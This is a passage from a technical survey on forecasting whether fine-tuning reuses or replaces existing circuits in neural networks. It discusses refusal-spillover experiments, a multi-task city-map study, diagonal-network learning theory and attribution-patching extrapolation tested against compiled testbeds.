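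This looks like reuse, with the old circuit still detecting the task and a new response attached to it. But a two-layer model has few other places where a new mechanism could form. One-layer models couldn't learn the original tasks, and the researchers patched only second-layer components after fine-tuning. The inserted signals also came from the fine-tuned model, so overwritten keys could have had the same effect, as in the earlier `is_x` example. Inserting keys from the *pretrained* model would help to distinguish reuse from overwriting.

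### A shared circuit as a forecast

The results support the forecast that if switching off a component damages two tasks about equally, fine-tuning a model to refuse one of them will make it refuse the other too, at least for a while. This predicts a side effect of fine-tuning. It doesn't help predict whether fine-tuning will reuse or replace a mechanism, because the researchers interpreted the outcome as reuse in both groups.

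The researchers chose the predictor after finding the difference in spillover. They looked for a difference in the circuits and proposed that shared circuitry was the cause. They then checked this across models with different learning rates, batch sizes, widths and other settings. For each model, they measured the difference in how much removing each component harmed the two tasks, and added up these differences to get a specialisation score. The correlation between that score and the peak rate of unwanted refusals was −0.70 in two-layer models and −0.21 in four-layer models.

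Both correlations are statistically significant, but specialisation accounts for about 49% of the variation in spillover in two-layer networks and only about 4% in four-layer ones. It may therefore be of little use for predicting spillover in much deeper networks.

The two-layer correlation has other possible explanations too. It pools models from both kinds of pretraining, which differ in more than their circuits. For instance, a linear probe can read the task from the imbalanced models but not from most of the balanced ones. The researchers found some balanced models that happened to specialise, and these refused the kept task less often, which is better evidence that specialisation itself matters. However, they say the plot covers all runs. If those include models that never learned to tell the tasks apart, part of the correlation is trivial, because such models couldn't refuse just one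 task.

The p-value of the two-layer correlation implies about 1,000 runs, but every run uses the same pair of tasks, so these runs are weak evidence that shared circuits predict spillover between other tasks.

Whether two tasks appear to share parts of a model also depends on the size of the parts compared. Bruijns and colleagues switched off a whole attention layer, which has four heads, so two tasks that used different heads in that layer would still appear to share it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that part size made a large difference to overlap in language models. In the Gemma-2 models, the circuits identified by one discovery method for any two of six tasks had 62% to 100% of their combined components in common. When the study compared individual neurons, the overlap was at most 19% in any model, except between two closely related tasks.

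*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two tasks with more important components in common also interfere more when a model is fine-tuned on one of them. To test more directly whether the shared components cause this interference, the researchers froze them, trained only the rest of the model on the first task, and measured how performance on the second changed. If they do, freezing them should recover part of the performance lost on the second task. The balanced copying models would suit this test well because researchers already know that both tasks use the same attention layer.

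### The same forecast in an artificial language

Bruijns and colleagues extended the comparison to four-layer models trained on short profiles, such as "This person is named Bob, lives in Paris". Five rules restrict which facts can appear together. For example, anyone with a pet crane must be a doctor, which overrides the rule that everyone named Alice is a builder. In the balanced group, 40% of pretraining sentences broke the rules throughout, while in the imbalanced group the share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total exposure to rule-breaking sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on only rule-following sentences, using 20 random seeds per group.

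When writing freely, the fine-tuned models in both groups almost never broke a rule. The researchers then gave them the beginning of a sentence that triggered a rule and measured the probability of a forbidden ending. That probability was clearly lower in the imbalanced group, although the two groups had been similar at the end of pretraining.

The imbalanced models also relied more on the first attention layer to check whether a rule applied. When the researchers blocked attention from the end of the sentence to the word that triggered the rule, the probability of a forbidden ending rose more in these models. This difference appeared during pretraining, so a forecaster could have measured it before fine-tuning.

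When the share of rule-breaking sentences fell from 80% to 5% during pretraining, the models broke fewer rules at the end of pretraining than models trained on the rising schedule. But after fine-tuning they did worse than the rising-schedule models, and no better than models that had seen 80% rule-breaking sentences throughout. Ranking the falling-schedule and rising-schedule models by their behaviour just before fine-tuning would therefore have predicted the wrong order.

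In the copying experiments, by contrast, either task could come first, as long as the model learned them one after the other. All 30 models that learned copy-first early went on to learn both tasks, with little spillover. In the artificial language, it mattered that models saw mostly rule-following sentences first. Models trained with 5% rule-breaking sentences throughout did about as well as those on the rising schedule, which suggests that early exposure to the rules may explain the result without separate circuits. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, report a benefit of early exposure in language models of 135 million and one billion weights. The first-layer measurements cover only the balanced and rising schedules. Measuring the falling schedule too would help show whether the location of the rule-checking predicts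 anything that the order of the data doesn't.

### Seven tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used a map as the known structure behind the data. The map contains 5,075 real cities, each with a random identification number. The models never see the coordinates. They see only questions and answers from seven geometric tasks:

- the distance between two cities
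- the area of a triangle of cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- whether a city lies inside the shape formed by others
- the perimeter of a shape
- whether two lines between cities cross

Park first trained separate six-layer transformers on each task. All except the crossing models learned their task, and a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from their activations. But the models arranged the cities very differently. Those trained on distance formed thread-like structures, for example, while those trained on angles formed something closer to a sheet.

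To compare these arrangements, Park used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). It ignores where each city's vector points and compares the pattern of similarities among cities. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with one row per city, holding the vectors from two models. Multiplying each table by its own transpose gives $K = XX^T$ and $L = YY^T$, which contain a similarity for every pair of cities. After centring both,

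$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle_F}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F},$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The result runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, each model places three cities on a line:

| Model | City A | City B | City C | CKA with model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
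| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Model 2 has the same arrangement as model 1, flipped and stretched, so the two models match perfectly. Model 4 puts A and C in the same place, although A and C are the furthest apart in model 1.

CKA between single-task models was as low as 0.48, and the distance models were the least like the rest. Training on two tasks at once made the models much more alike, with a CKA above 0.84 for every pair, including pairs with no task in common. A model trained on all seven tasks learned them all, and the two main directions of variation in its activations showed a recognisable map of the world.

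### Adding a hundred new cities

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on questions about them from just one of the tasks. The fine-tuning data also included some of the original questions to limit forgetting. If the model placed the new cities on its shared map, it should have been able to answer questions about them in the other six tasks too.

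Scores for the tasks come in different units, so Park converted them to a common scale. For tasks measured by error, the improvement is

$$\frac{\log(e_{\text{before}}/e_{\text{after}})}{\log(e_{\text{before}}/e_{\text{ordinary}})},$$

where $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are the errors on Atlantis before and after fine-tuning, and $e_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the pretrained model's error on ordinary cities. If the error on Atlantis starts at 1,000 and the error on ordinary cities is 10, reducing the Atlantis error to 100 scores 0.5.

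The scores form a *generalisation matrix*, with a row for each task used in fine-tuning and a column for each task tested. Training on angles improved answers about Atlantis on every task, while training on distance improved them only on distance. When training on one task improved the others a lot, training on the others often improved that task only a little, although this pattern was noisy.

Park found that these scores correlated with the CKA values from the single-task models. Training on one task tended to help more with another if the two had produced similar arrangements of the cities when learned alone. This is surprising because the fine-tuned model shared no trained weights with the single-task models and had learned all seven tasks together on what looked like one common map.

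Park suggests that this happens because a model can answer questions using a shared map, even though fine-tuning on certain tasks changes something else. Training on distance would then store the new cities in directions that the model doesn't use for the other tasks. Park calls such tasks *divergent*, meaning that they have a low CKA with the others when learned alone.

Park also tested whether a divergent task harms learning or merely fails to help, by fine-tuning models on all 21 pairs of tasks. Park compared each result with a "best-teacher" rule, which predicts that a pair will do as well on each test as the better of its two tasks would alone. For example, if training on angles alone raises the compass score to 0.8 and training on distance alone raises it to 0.1, training on both should give 0.8. The pairs that fell clearly below this prediction all included distance, so in those pairs,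 adding distance questions reduced what the model would have learned from the other task.

Park found a similar pattern with a linear probe trained on ordinary cities and then used to locate the new ones. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning data included distance. The Atlantic location doesn't explain these errors, because a model trained on data that included Atlantis throughout pretraining placed it as accurately as anywhere else. Including distance also did harm in a model with about four times as many weights, which makes a simple lack of capacity a less likely explanation.

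### How well did similarity predict the result?

Park gives no correlation coefficient for the main result. The paper says in one place that CKA "partially" predicts generalisation and in another that it "weakly" does. A shorter version, *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning*, also uses "partially". Without a coefficient, we can't compare CKA with a simple baseline, such as how well fine-tuning on each task generalises on average.

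CKA also can't predict the matrix's most striking feature, its asymmetry. Training on angles helped with distance, but training on distance didn't help with angles. CKA has the same value for the pair in either order, so no rule based on that value alone could forecast both outcomes correctly.

There are few independent cases. Six tasks remain after excluding crossing, which no model learned alone. They give 30 ordered pairs but only 15 different CKA values, five of which involve distance. Park doesn't report whether the correlation holds without distance.

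Park defined "divergent" only after fine-tuning had shown the correlation, and distance is the only task that meets the definition. The pair experiment is a fairer test. Distance was already known to work poorly as a training task, but that did not imply it would do harm when paired with another task. Still, with only one divergent task, some other peculiarity of distance could be responsible. For example, distance questions involve just two cities, so each answer may give too little information about where a new city belongs. This explanation is doubtful, since compass questions also involve two cities and the combination of compass and angle worked well. Ruling out other peculiarities of distance would require testing several divergent tasks.

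The meaning of a low CKA is also uncertain. According to a companion paper, *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, every model contains a linear map of the world, and training on several tasks makes that map larger relative to everything else. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so a distance model could have a good map and still score low because something else dominates its activations. A high score can mislead too. Based on experiments with image models, *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that when the test items span many categories, CKA measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. In Park's data, a broad division of cities by continent might have a similar effect.

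Of the two studies, Park's comes closer to testing a forecast of reuse, because its outcomes vary. After training on some tasks, the model appears to use its existing map for the new cities, and after training on distance it appears to bypass the map. The correlation, however, measures the outcome only by how well the model answered. The evidence for the mechanism comes from probes, and Park did not change a city's position on the internal map to see whether the answers changed accordingly. Park describes the findings as correlational and doesn't claim that raising the CKA between two tasks would improve fine-tuning.

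### Predictors tested on more cases

Predictors measured in language models have had more varied tests. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examined 70 relations (types of fact, such as the link between a country and its capital) in 11 models. It measured how easily a linear readout could recover each relation before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned the model on a new relation built on the old one. The new relation generalised better when the old one was easier to recover. In MiniCPM5-2B-Base, the correlation between the two was 0.92 or 0.93 in each of three runs, each with new, randomly generated pairings for the facts.

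Readability predicted the result better than the model's recall of the old facts did, and it remained predictive after controlling for recall, the size of the relation and how often its subjects appeared. A test on seventy relations is far more informative than one on a single pair of copying tasks or a single divergent task. But the predicted outcome is again generalisation, not reuse itself. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) also finds that pretrained representations predict how models generalise after fine-tuning.

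*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compared the main directions of models' weight matrices (their singular vectors) before and after fine-tuning, and found no consistent correlation between how similar the directions stayed and how well the models performed. The paper attributes this mainly to differences in how developers had fine-tuned the models. Freezing part of a model or using a tiny learning rate keeps the directions similar whether or not the model learns the new task. The comparison also requires the fine-tuned weights, so it could not have been used as a forecast even if the correlation had been strong.

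## Can the outcome be calculated before training?

Bruijns et al. and Park found their predictors by fine-tuning models and looking for something that correlated with the results. TuneAhead, the accuracy forecaster by Luo et al., also learns from past runs. A forecast can instead come from equations. For some networks too simple to contain a circuit with several steps, theorists have worked out exactly which solution fine-tuning will reach. For large language models, one group extrapolates from a short trial run to estimate how important each component will become. This method applies to real circuits, but nobody appears to have tested it on a known one.

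### A task with known features

In a *teacher-student* experiment, a researcher chooses the weights of one network, the teacher, and trains a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. The researcher therefore knows exactly which features of the input matter. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, used one teacher for pretraining and another for fine-tuning, and varied how many features the two shared. In this setup, reuse means that the fine-tuned student relies on features of the pretraining teacher.

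Their simplest student is a *diagonal linear network*. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, $\sum_d \beta_d x_d$, but each weight $\beta_d$ is the product of a hidden weight and a readout weight (with separate pairs for positive and negative values). During training, the gradient of each factor is proportional to the other, so the network learns a feature faster when its hidden weight is large. Pretraining leaves large hidden weights on the features it used, which makes them faster to learn in fine-tuning.

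Lippl and Lindsey reset every readout weight to the same size, $\gamma$, before fine-tuning. When there are few fine-tuning examples, many different solutions fit them perfectly. If the weights were tiny before pretraining and training proceeds in very small steps, the student ends at the solution with the smallest value of

$$Q = \sum_d s_d\, q\!\left(\frac{2\beta_d}{s_d}\right),\qquad s_d = |\beta_d^{\text{aux}}| + \gamma^2,$$

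$$q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}(z/2).$$

Here $\beta_d^{\text{aux}}$ is the weight of feature $d$ after pretraining, $\beta_d$ is its weight after fine-tuning, and $s_d$ measures the feature's head start. The penalty describes which of the perfect solutions gradient descent reaches, and is not a term added to the loss.

For example, a student might have an old feature, which pretraining used, and a new feature, which it did not, so that $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.01$. The fine-tuning data consist of one example, whose correct answer is 1. If both features equal 1, the student could put a weight of 1 on the old feature, with a penalty of 0.93, or on the new feature, with a penalty of 8.62. The solution with the lowest penalty relies almost entirely on the old feature. If the old feature instead equals 0.2, relying on it alone would require a weight of 5, with a penalty of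 14.9, so most of the answer comes from the new feature.

| Old feature's value | New feature's value | Old feature's weight | New feature's weight | Share of the answer from the old feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 24% |

This forecasts reuse from only the pretrained weights and the new data, and it gives a number that can be checked against the student after training.

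### Lazy, rich and nested

Lippl and Lindsey summarise the penalty with two sensitivities. The *ℓ-order* is the percentage by which a feature's penalty rises when its fine-tuned weight grows by 1%. *Feature dependence* is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the feature's pretrained weight grows by 1%. The table gives both for a feature that needs a fine-tuned weight of 1, with $\gamma = 0$.

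| Pretrained weight | ℓ-order | Feature dependence | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | −1.00 | Lazy |
| 1 | 1.89 | −0.89 | Nearly lazy |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | −0.43 | Nested feature selection |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | −0.15 | Close to rich |

An ℓ-order of 2 means that the penalty grows with the square of the weight, so two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of one weight of 1. The student therefore spreads weight over many features. At an ℓ-order of 1, spreading the weight doesn't reduce the penalty, and the student uses only a few features. A feature dependence of −1 means that doubling the pretrained weight halves the penalty, while at 0 the pretrained weight has no effect on it.

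In the *lazy* regime, the student reuses its old features broadly, including those that are only slightly useful. In the *rich* regime, it picks a few features that fit the data, whether old or new, so it is likely to replace an old feature whenever a new one fits better. In *nested feature selection*, which lies between them, the student picks a few of its old features. The two sensitivities always add up to 1 in this theory, so a stronger preference for few features comes with a weaker preference for old ones. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) defines fine-tuning more narrowly, as lazy training on the second task, which rules out new features.

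Multiplying all the weights by a constant after pretraining moves a student between regimes. When $\gamma = 0$, the head start is the square of the hidden weight, so multiplying the weights by 0.1 reduces it from 1 to 0.01. This rescaling keeps the student's old features but changes the forecast for them.

### Did the students behave as calculated?

The diagonal students had 1,000 inputs, and the pretraining teacher used 40 of them. When the fine-tuning teacher shared 20 or 30 of its 40 features with the pretraining teacher, fine-tuned students did better than students trained from scratch, so they had benefited from features learned in pretraining. They also did better than students whose hidden weights stayed frozen, so they had also learned new features.

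Lippl and Lindsey then let the second teacher use only a small subset of the 40 old features. Ordinary fine-tuning gained little from a smaller subset, as the nearly lazy row of the table implies. After the researchers scaled the weights down, students needed fewer examples when the subset was smaller. Scaling down also reduced the share of the students' final weights on the 40 old features. The researchers could measure this reuse directly because the features are known.

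They repeated the tests with *ReLU* students, which have 1,000 hidden units. Each unit responds to a direction in the input, and its output is zero below a threshold. Fine-tuning can rotate these directions, so an old unit may remain in altered form, between reuse and overwriting. These students showed nested feature selection without rescaling. Multiplying their weights by 10 made them lazy, and multiplying by 0.1 made them rich.

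Lippl and Lindsey say that they derived nearly all their predictions from the formulas before running the simulations. The exception is nested selection in unscaled ReLU students, which they saw in the simulations first and label a postdiction. They predicted which students would do better but gave no probabilities. The ReLU formula also has a weaker basis, because it assumes that fine-tuning makes the smallest possible change to the weights instead of deriving what gradient descent does.

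In deeper networks the equations no longer provide a forecast. Lippl and Lindsey pretrained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 98 image categories and fine-tuned it on two others. Scaling its weights down improved the result. With the smaller weights, the network's internal representation used fewer dimensions after fine-tuning than before, and nearly all of them came from pretraining, as nested selection would predict. A vision transformer showed the same pattern without rescaling, and rescaling made it worse. The theory could not predict which scaling each architecture would need.

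### Same behaviour, different forecast

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the diagonal theory to other starting weights. One of its variables, $\lambda$, compares the sizes of the two layers before pretraining, from −1, where the readout weights dominate, to 1, where the hidden weights do. It doesn't affect the function the student learns in pretraining, but it does affect fine-tuning. If the readout weights restart from zero, the paper's formula multiplies every head start by $1+\lambda$.

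For the second row of the two-feature example, this means the old feature supplies 24% of the answer when $\lambda = 0$, 37% when $\lambda = 0.99$, and 0.7% when $\lambda = -0.99$. Before fine-tuning, the three students would give the same answer to every question, so testing a pretrained model's behaviour would not be enough to forecast reuse, even in a network this simple.

Anguita and colleagues also found a regime that Lippl and Lindsey's assumptions had excluded. If the weights start out large, or the new readout weights are large, fine-tuning is lazy but pretraining has no influence on the result. The two sensitivities can then add up to anything from 1 to 2, so the exact trade-off was a special case. They calculated the student's error on new data with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and simulations matched the calculation. The lazy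 regime with pretrained features did best when the two tasks used identical features, and a nearly rich regime did best when the tasks shared none.

They also tested the theory on image classifiers, using 50 random choices of categories. Making the early layers smaller before pretraining generally improved fine-tuning, as predicted, although the different sizes did not always rank in a consistent order. They did not control how many features the tasks shared, so the results are evidence about accuracy but do not test a forecast of reuse for a particular network.

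The outcome also depends on the training procedure. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) start with a student network whose hidden units already match all but one of the teacher's features. A spare unit, which starts very small and points in a random direction, must learn the last one. They prove that if the readout weights train far faster than the hidden weights, the spare unit turns towards the missing feature while the old units stay in place. The number of examples required grows with the number of inputs to the network, but not with the number of old features. The proof needs many more inputs than features and assumes the features point in unrelated directions.

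In an experiment with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, this procedure left the old features almost unchanged, while training both layers at the same rate distorted them. Both procedures used the same starting weights and data and reached nearly zero training error, so a forecaster who knew only the starting weights and data could not have predicted whether the old features would survive.

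Under the two-speed procedure, a spare unit's direction changes at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a unit a tenth as large turns 100 times as fast. The amount of noise researchers add to the idle units of a compiled transformer could therefore change the forecast.

The outcome also depends on how similar the new task is to the old one. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) found that students reused their specialised units for similar tasks, activated unused units for unrelated tasks, and did some of both for tasks in between. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) shows that this pattern can break down when the starting weights make units less likely to specialise.

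Theorists have begun to analyse attention. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) predicts the test error of a simplified attention model after pretraining and fine-tuning, and its predictions closely match simulations. But it does not predict which mechanism produces the answers. The diagonal and two-layer students have no intermediate variables like `is_x` that later steps read, so their theories predict which ingredients a network will use but not which algorithm it will run.

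### Extrapolating a component's importance

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues start from *attribution patching*, which estimates how much the output would change if one component's activation came from a different input:

$$E_\theta(a) = f(A(x_c)) - f(A(x_r)) \approx \big(A(x_c)-A(x_r)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ is the component, $A(x_c)$ is its activation on the original input, $A(x_r)$ is its activation on an altered input, $f$ is a measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer, and $\theta$ is the set of all the model's weights. If the activation is 0.5 on one input and 0.2 on the other, and $f$ changes at a rate of 2 per unit of activation, the estimated importance is 0.6. Actually swapping activations takes a separate run for each component, while attribution patching covers all components with two forward runs and one backward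 run to calculate the gradients.

To forecast importance after fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues add an extrapolated change to the present value:

$$E_{\text{after}}(a) \approx E_\theta(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

- $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights during a trial run, which uses 1% of the training data, once, at 1% of the normal learning rate.
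- $S(\theta)$ is the gradient of the component's importance with respect to the weights, or how fast its importance changes as the weights move.
- $K$, the *step scalar*, is the assumed ratio between the distance covered by full fine-tuning and the distance covered by the trial run.

The formula averages the rates of change at the two ends of the path, multiplies that average by the distance, and adds the result to the starting value. If a component's importance is initially 1, and rises by 0.02 per trial-run length at the start and by 0.04 at $K = 50$, the forecast is $1 + 0.03 \times 50 = 2.5$.

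The main assumption is that fine-tuning keeps moving the weights in the direction of the trial run. Adding up the gradient of $E$ along a straight line gives exactly the difference in $E$ between its ends, so the formula approximates the ordinary attribution score of a model with weights $\theta + K\Delta\theta$. Under the same assumption, a researcher could more simply build that model and score it directly. Chen and colleagues compare their forecast with scores from the original and trial models, but not with scores from the model at $\theta + K\Delta\theta$.

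They also approximate the second derivatives in $S$ with the difference between the gradients of the trial model and the original model. In their test, circuits found with this approximation were closer to the fully fine-tuned circuit than circuits found with the exact derivatives, which suggests that the derivation isn't the whole reason the method works.

Each forecast averages the results from ten values of $K$. The best range of $K$ was about 10 to 80 for tasks the model could hardly do at first, and 0 to 10 for tasks it already partly knew. The choice of $K$ matters a great deal because, even for the top-ranked components, the extrapolated change was at least ten times the present importance. Nearly all of the forecast therefore comes from the trial run.

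### Results in language models

Chen and colleagues mainly used the rankings to decide where to train. In one version, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B with *LoRA*, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They gave larger matrices to higher-ranked components. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Basis for ranking components | Boolean logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
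| No ranking | 99.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| Importance in the original model | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Importance in the trial model | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| Forecast importance | 100% | 100% |

The strongest published competitor, CircuitLoRA, reached 97.7% and 98.6%. The forecast had a clearer advantage when Chen and colleagues trained only the highest-ranked 20% of individual weights. It reached 98.8% on arithmetic, compared with 87.2% for the trial model's ranking and 55.8% for the original model's. Their method also gave the best accuracy on five- and six-step arithmetic in LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B, although the time needed to rank components rose steeply with model size.

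These results show that the rankings are useful, but not that they describe the fine-tuned circuit. Chen and colleagues compared rankings directly on four other tasks and found that only 18% to 22% of the trial model's top 50 components were also in the final top 50, no better than the original model's list. Yet training guided by the trial model was almost as accurate as training guided by the forecast in the table above, so a list can evidently help in choosing where to train without accurately describing the final mechanism.

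*Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also ranks attention heads and MLP blocks by attribution before training, then trains only the chosen ones. On a set of image tasks, its best result was within 0.1 points of the most accurate alternative. Training only the chosen components makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling, because frozen components are unlikely to take over the task. A fair test has to train the whole model, as Chen and colleagues did when they compared the top-50 lists.

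### From a ranking to a label

When the circuit is known, a simple rule for turning Chen and colleagues' ranking into a label could get both overwriting and wrappers wrong. The rule would add up the forecast importance of the circuit's components and predict reuse if they have most of the total. Overwriting can leave the same components important, in which case the rule would predict reuse. A wrapper can take a large share of the total while the old circuit still supplies its input, so the rule could miss that the old circuit is still in use.

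It would be better to forecast the effect of a named variable. In the earlier `frac_prevs` example, the model is fine-tuned to output the fraction of tokens that are *not* *x*. Inserting the pretrained model's `is_x` values for *aaax* into a run on *xxax* changes two of the four values from 1 to 0. Before fine-tuning, the model averages these values, and because averaging is linear, attribution patching gives the exact effect, −0.5. After fine-tuning, the effect should be +0.5 if the model still uses `is_x`, and 0 if it has bypassed or overwritten it. Dividing the forecast effect by 0.5 gives a forecast of $r$, the share of the change expected under reuse, which the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 proposed earlier convert into a label.

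The label depends heavily on $K$. Suppose the model will in fact reuse `is_x`, and the effect changes at a constant rate from −0.5 to +0.5 during fine-tuning.

| Share of the true distance extrapolated | Forecast effect | Forecast $r$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Replacement |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 | Mixed |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.8 | Reuse |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 | Reuse |

A forecaster who stops halfway would predict replacement even with a perfectly accurate gradient. Errors of this size hardly matter for choosing where to train, but they can reverse a label. The spread over $K$ could also give a probability. If seven of ten sampled values give the label "reuse", the forecast might start at 70%. Researchers would have to check on other runs whether such figures are well calibrated before giving them a Brier score.

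A test on compiled models could then go as follows.

1. Compile several programs, and modify the models so that replacement is possible. Compare attribution patching with real swaps of every variable, and record where they disagree.
2. Carry out the trial run and write down a probability of reuse. Choose the range of $K$ from pilot runs on other families of tasks, without looking at the final model.
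3. Fine-tune the whole model.
4. Measure $r$ with real swaps, so that the method isn't judged by its own approximation.
5. Compare the forecast's score with the scores of simpler rivals, including the usual rate of reuse, the trial model's attributions and those of the model at $\theta + K\Delta\theta$.

### Where the estimate should fail

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation. In a compiled model, researchers can work out where this is false before running anything. The clearest case is saturated attention. In Tracr's sorting program, changing `target_pos`, the variable for a token's place in the sorted list, makes an attention head copy a different token, so the answer depends completely on that variable. But the gradient through the head's attention scores is almost zero, so attribution patching should rate the variable as unimportant.

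*AtP* (2024) reports such misses in language models, especially for the queries and keys that determine where a head attends. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that an attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is about 100 for the weights of $10^{-44}$ in the compiled example. *AtP* corrects the gradient estimate by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

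That repair improves the estimate of current importance but not the extrapolation. The trial run has the same tiny gradients, so it gives almost no information about whether the head will later attend somewhere new.

Curved functions cause a different error. A compiled counter stores a count of $w$ as $v = 1/(1+w)$, and an MLP converts this back into $w$. Suppose a swap reduces the count from 3 to 1, which changes $v$ from 1/4 to 1/2. If the MLP followed the curve smoothly, its slope at 1/4 would be −16, so a first-order estimate would predict that the count falls by 4, to −1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for such curvature and notes that earlier work gives no general account of when the first-order estimate is reliable.

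The third problem is that a new mechanism may grow at an accelerating rate, which a better estimate of present importance would not solve. For example, a spare unit might have one incoming and one outgoing weight, both 0.01, and an effect equal to their product, 0.0001. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. If the trial run raises both weights by 5%, extrapolating in a straight line to $K = 80$ gives weights of 0.05 and an effect of 0.0025. But if each further stretch of training also adds 5% to the current values, the weights reach about 0.5 and the effect is about 0.25, a hundred times the forecast.

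This error biases the forecast towards predicting reuse of the old circuit, because a bypass often starts from small weights like these, while the old circuit starts from large ones. Researchers should therefore report the forecast's score separately for models that build a bypass.

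## How far do results from synthetic testbeds carry over to real language models?

A developer who wanted to use a forecasting method on a language model, after it had passed on models with known circuits, would have to rely on an argument like this:

1. On models with known circuits, the method's forecasts of reuse beat simple baselines.
2. They do so because of something those models share with ordinary trained networks, and not because of a quirk of the testbed.
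3. The same factors decide between reuse and replacement in small synthetic models and in language models.
4. Researchers can measure those factors in a language model well enough to make the forecast.
5. So the method's forecasts will also beat simple baselines on language models.

Testbeds alone can establish only the first premise, and nobody appears to have done that yet for compiled circuits. The rest of the argument depends on how language models differ from the testbeds and on whether fine-tuning has had similar effects on both.

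### What a pass or a failure shows

Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum bar. However, a method might fail on a compiled model and still do well on a language model, because compiled models, though easier than trained ones, are also strange. For example, saturated attention should make attribution patching miss the importance of `target_pos` in Tracr's sorting program, as described earlier, but attention in language models is seldom that extreme.

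How much a result should change a researcher's mind depends on how often good and bad methods would each pass. Let $a$ be the chance that a method which works on language models passes the test, and $b$ the chance that a method which doesn't work passes anyway. If half of all candidate methods work, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{a}{a+b},\qquad P(\text{works}\mid\text{fail}) = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}.$$

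The table applies these formulas to three invented testbeds.

| Testbed | $a$ | $b$ | Chance the method works after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and natural | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Easy but strange | 0.60 | 0.50 | 55% | 44% |
| Hard and natural | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% | 18% |

As in the top row, failing a minimum bar is strong evidence against a method, while passing is only weak evidence for it. If the testbed is strange enough to make good methods fail, neither result is very informative.

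With a known circuit, researchers can at least find out why a method failed. If they suspect saturated attention, they can lower the factor of 100 by which Tracr multiplies attention scores, check that the program still works, and run the method again. If the method now passes, saturation caused the failure. The failure could still matter for real language models, since *AtP* found that attribution patching makes similar mistakes in them.

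*InterpBench* describes its evaluation as a worst-case analysis. This can show that a circuit-finding tool sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail on language models, because the benchmark's models are not a random sample of what ordinary training produces. Gradient-based tools may also do badly on the benchmark only because its models have such small gradients. Successful forecasts need the same scrutiny, since a method might pass on unmodified compiled models just by always predicting reuse.

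### Size and shared components

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has one working MLP and one working attention head. The language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. A larger network has more places where a bypass could form, but it also has more existing abilities that could help with a new task, so a forecaster can't tell from size alone which outcome to expect. Circuits may also be harder to isolate in larger models. Gupta and colleagues could reverse most hint-following by resetting eight heads in models with seven to nine billion weights, but in a Qwen model with 14 billion, the effect was spread across more heads.

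Most testbeds have a single task, but the parts of a language model serve many. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* estimated circuits for six tasks, ranging from addition to science questions, in five models, and then switched each circuit off. When circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

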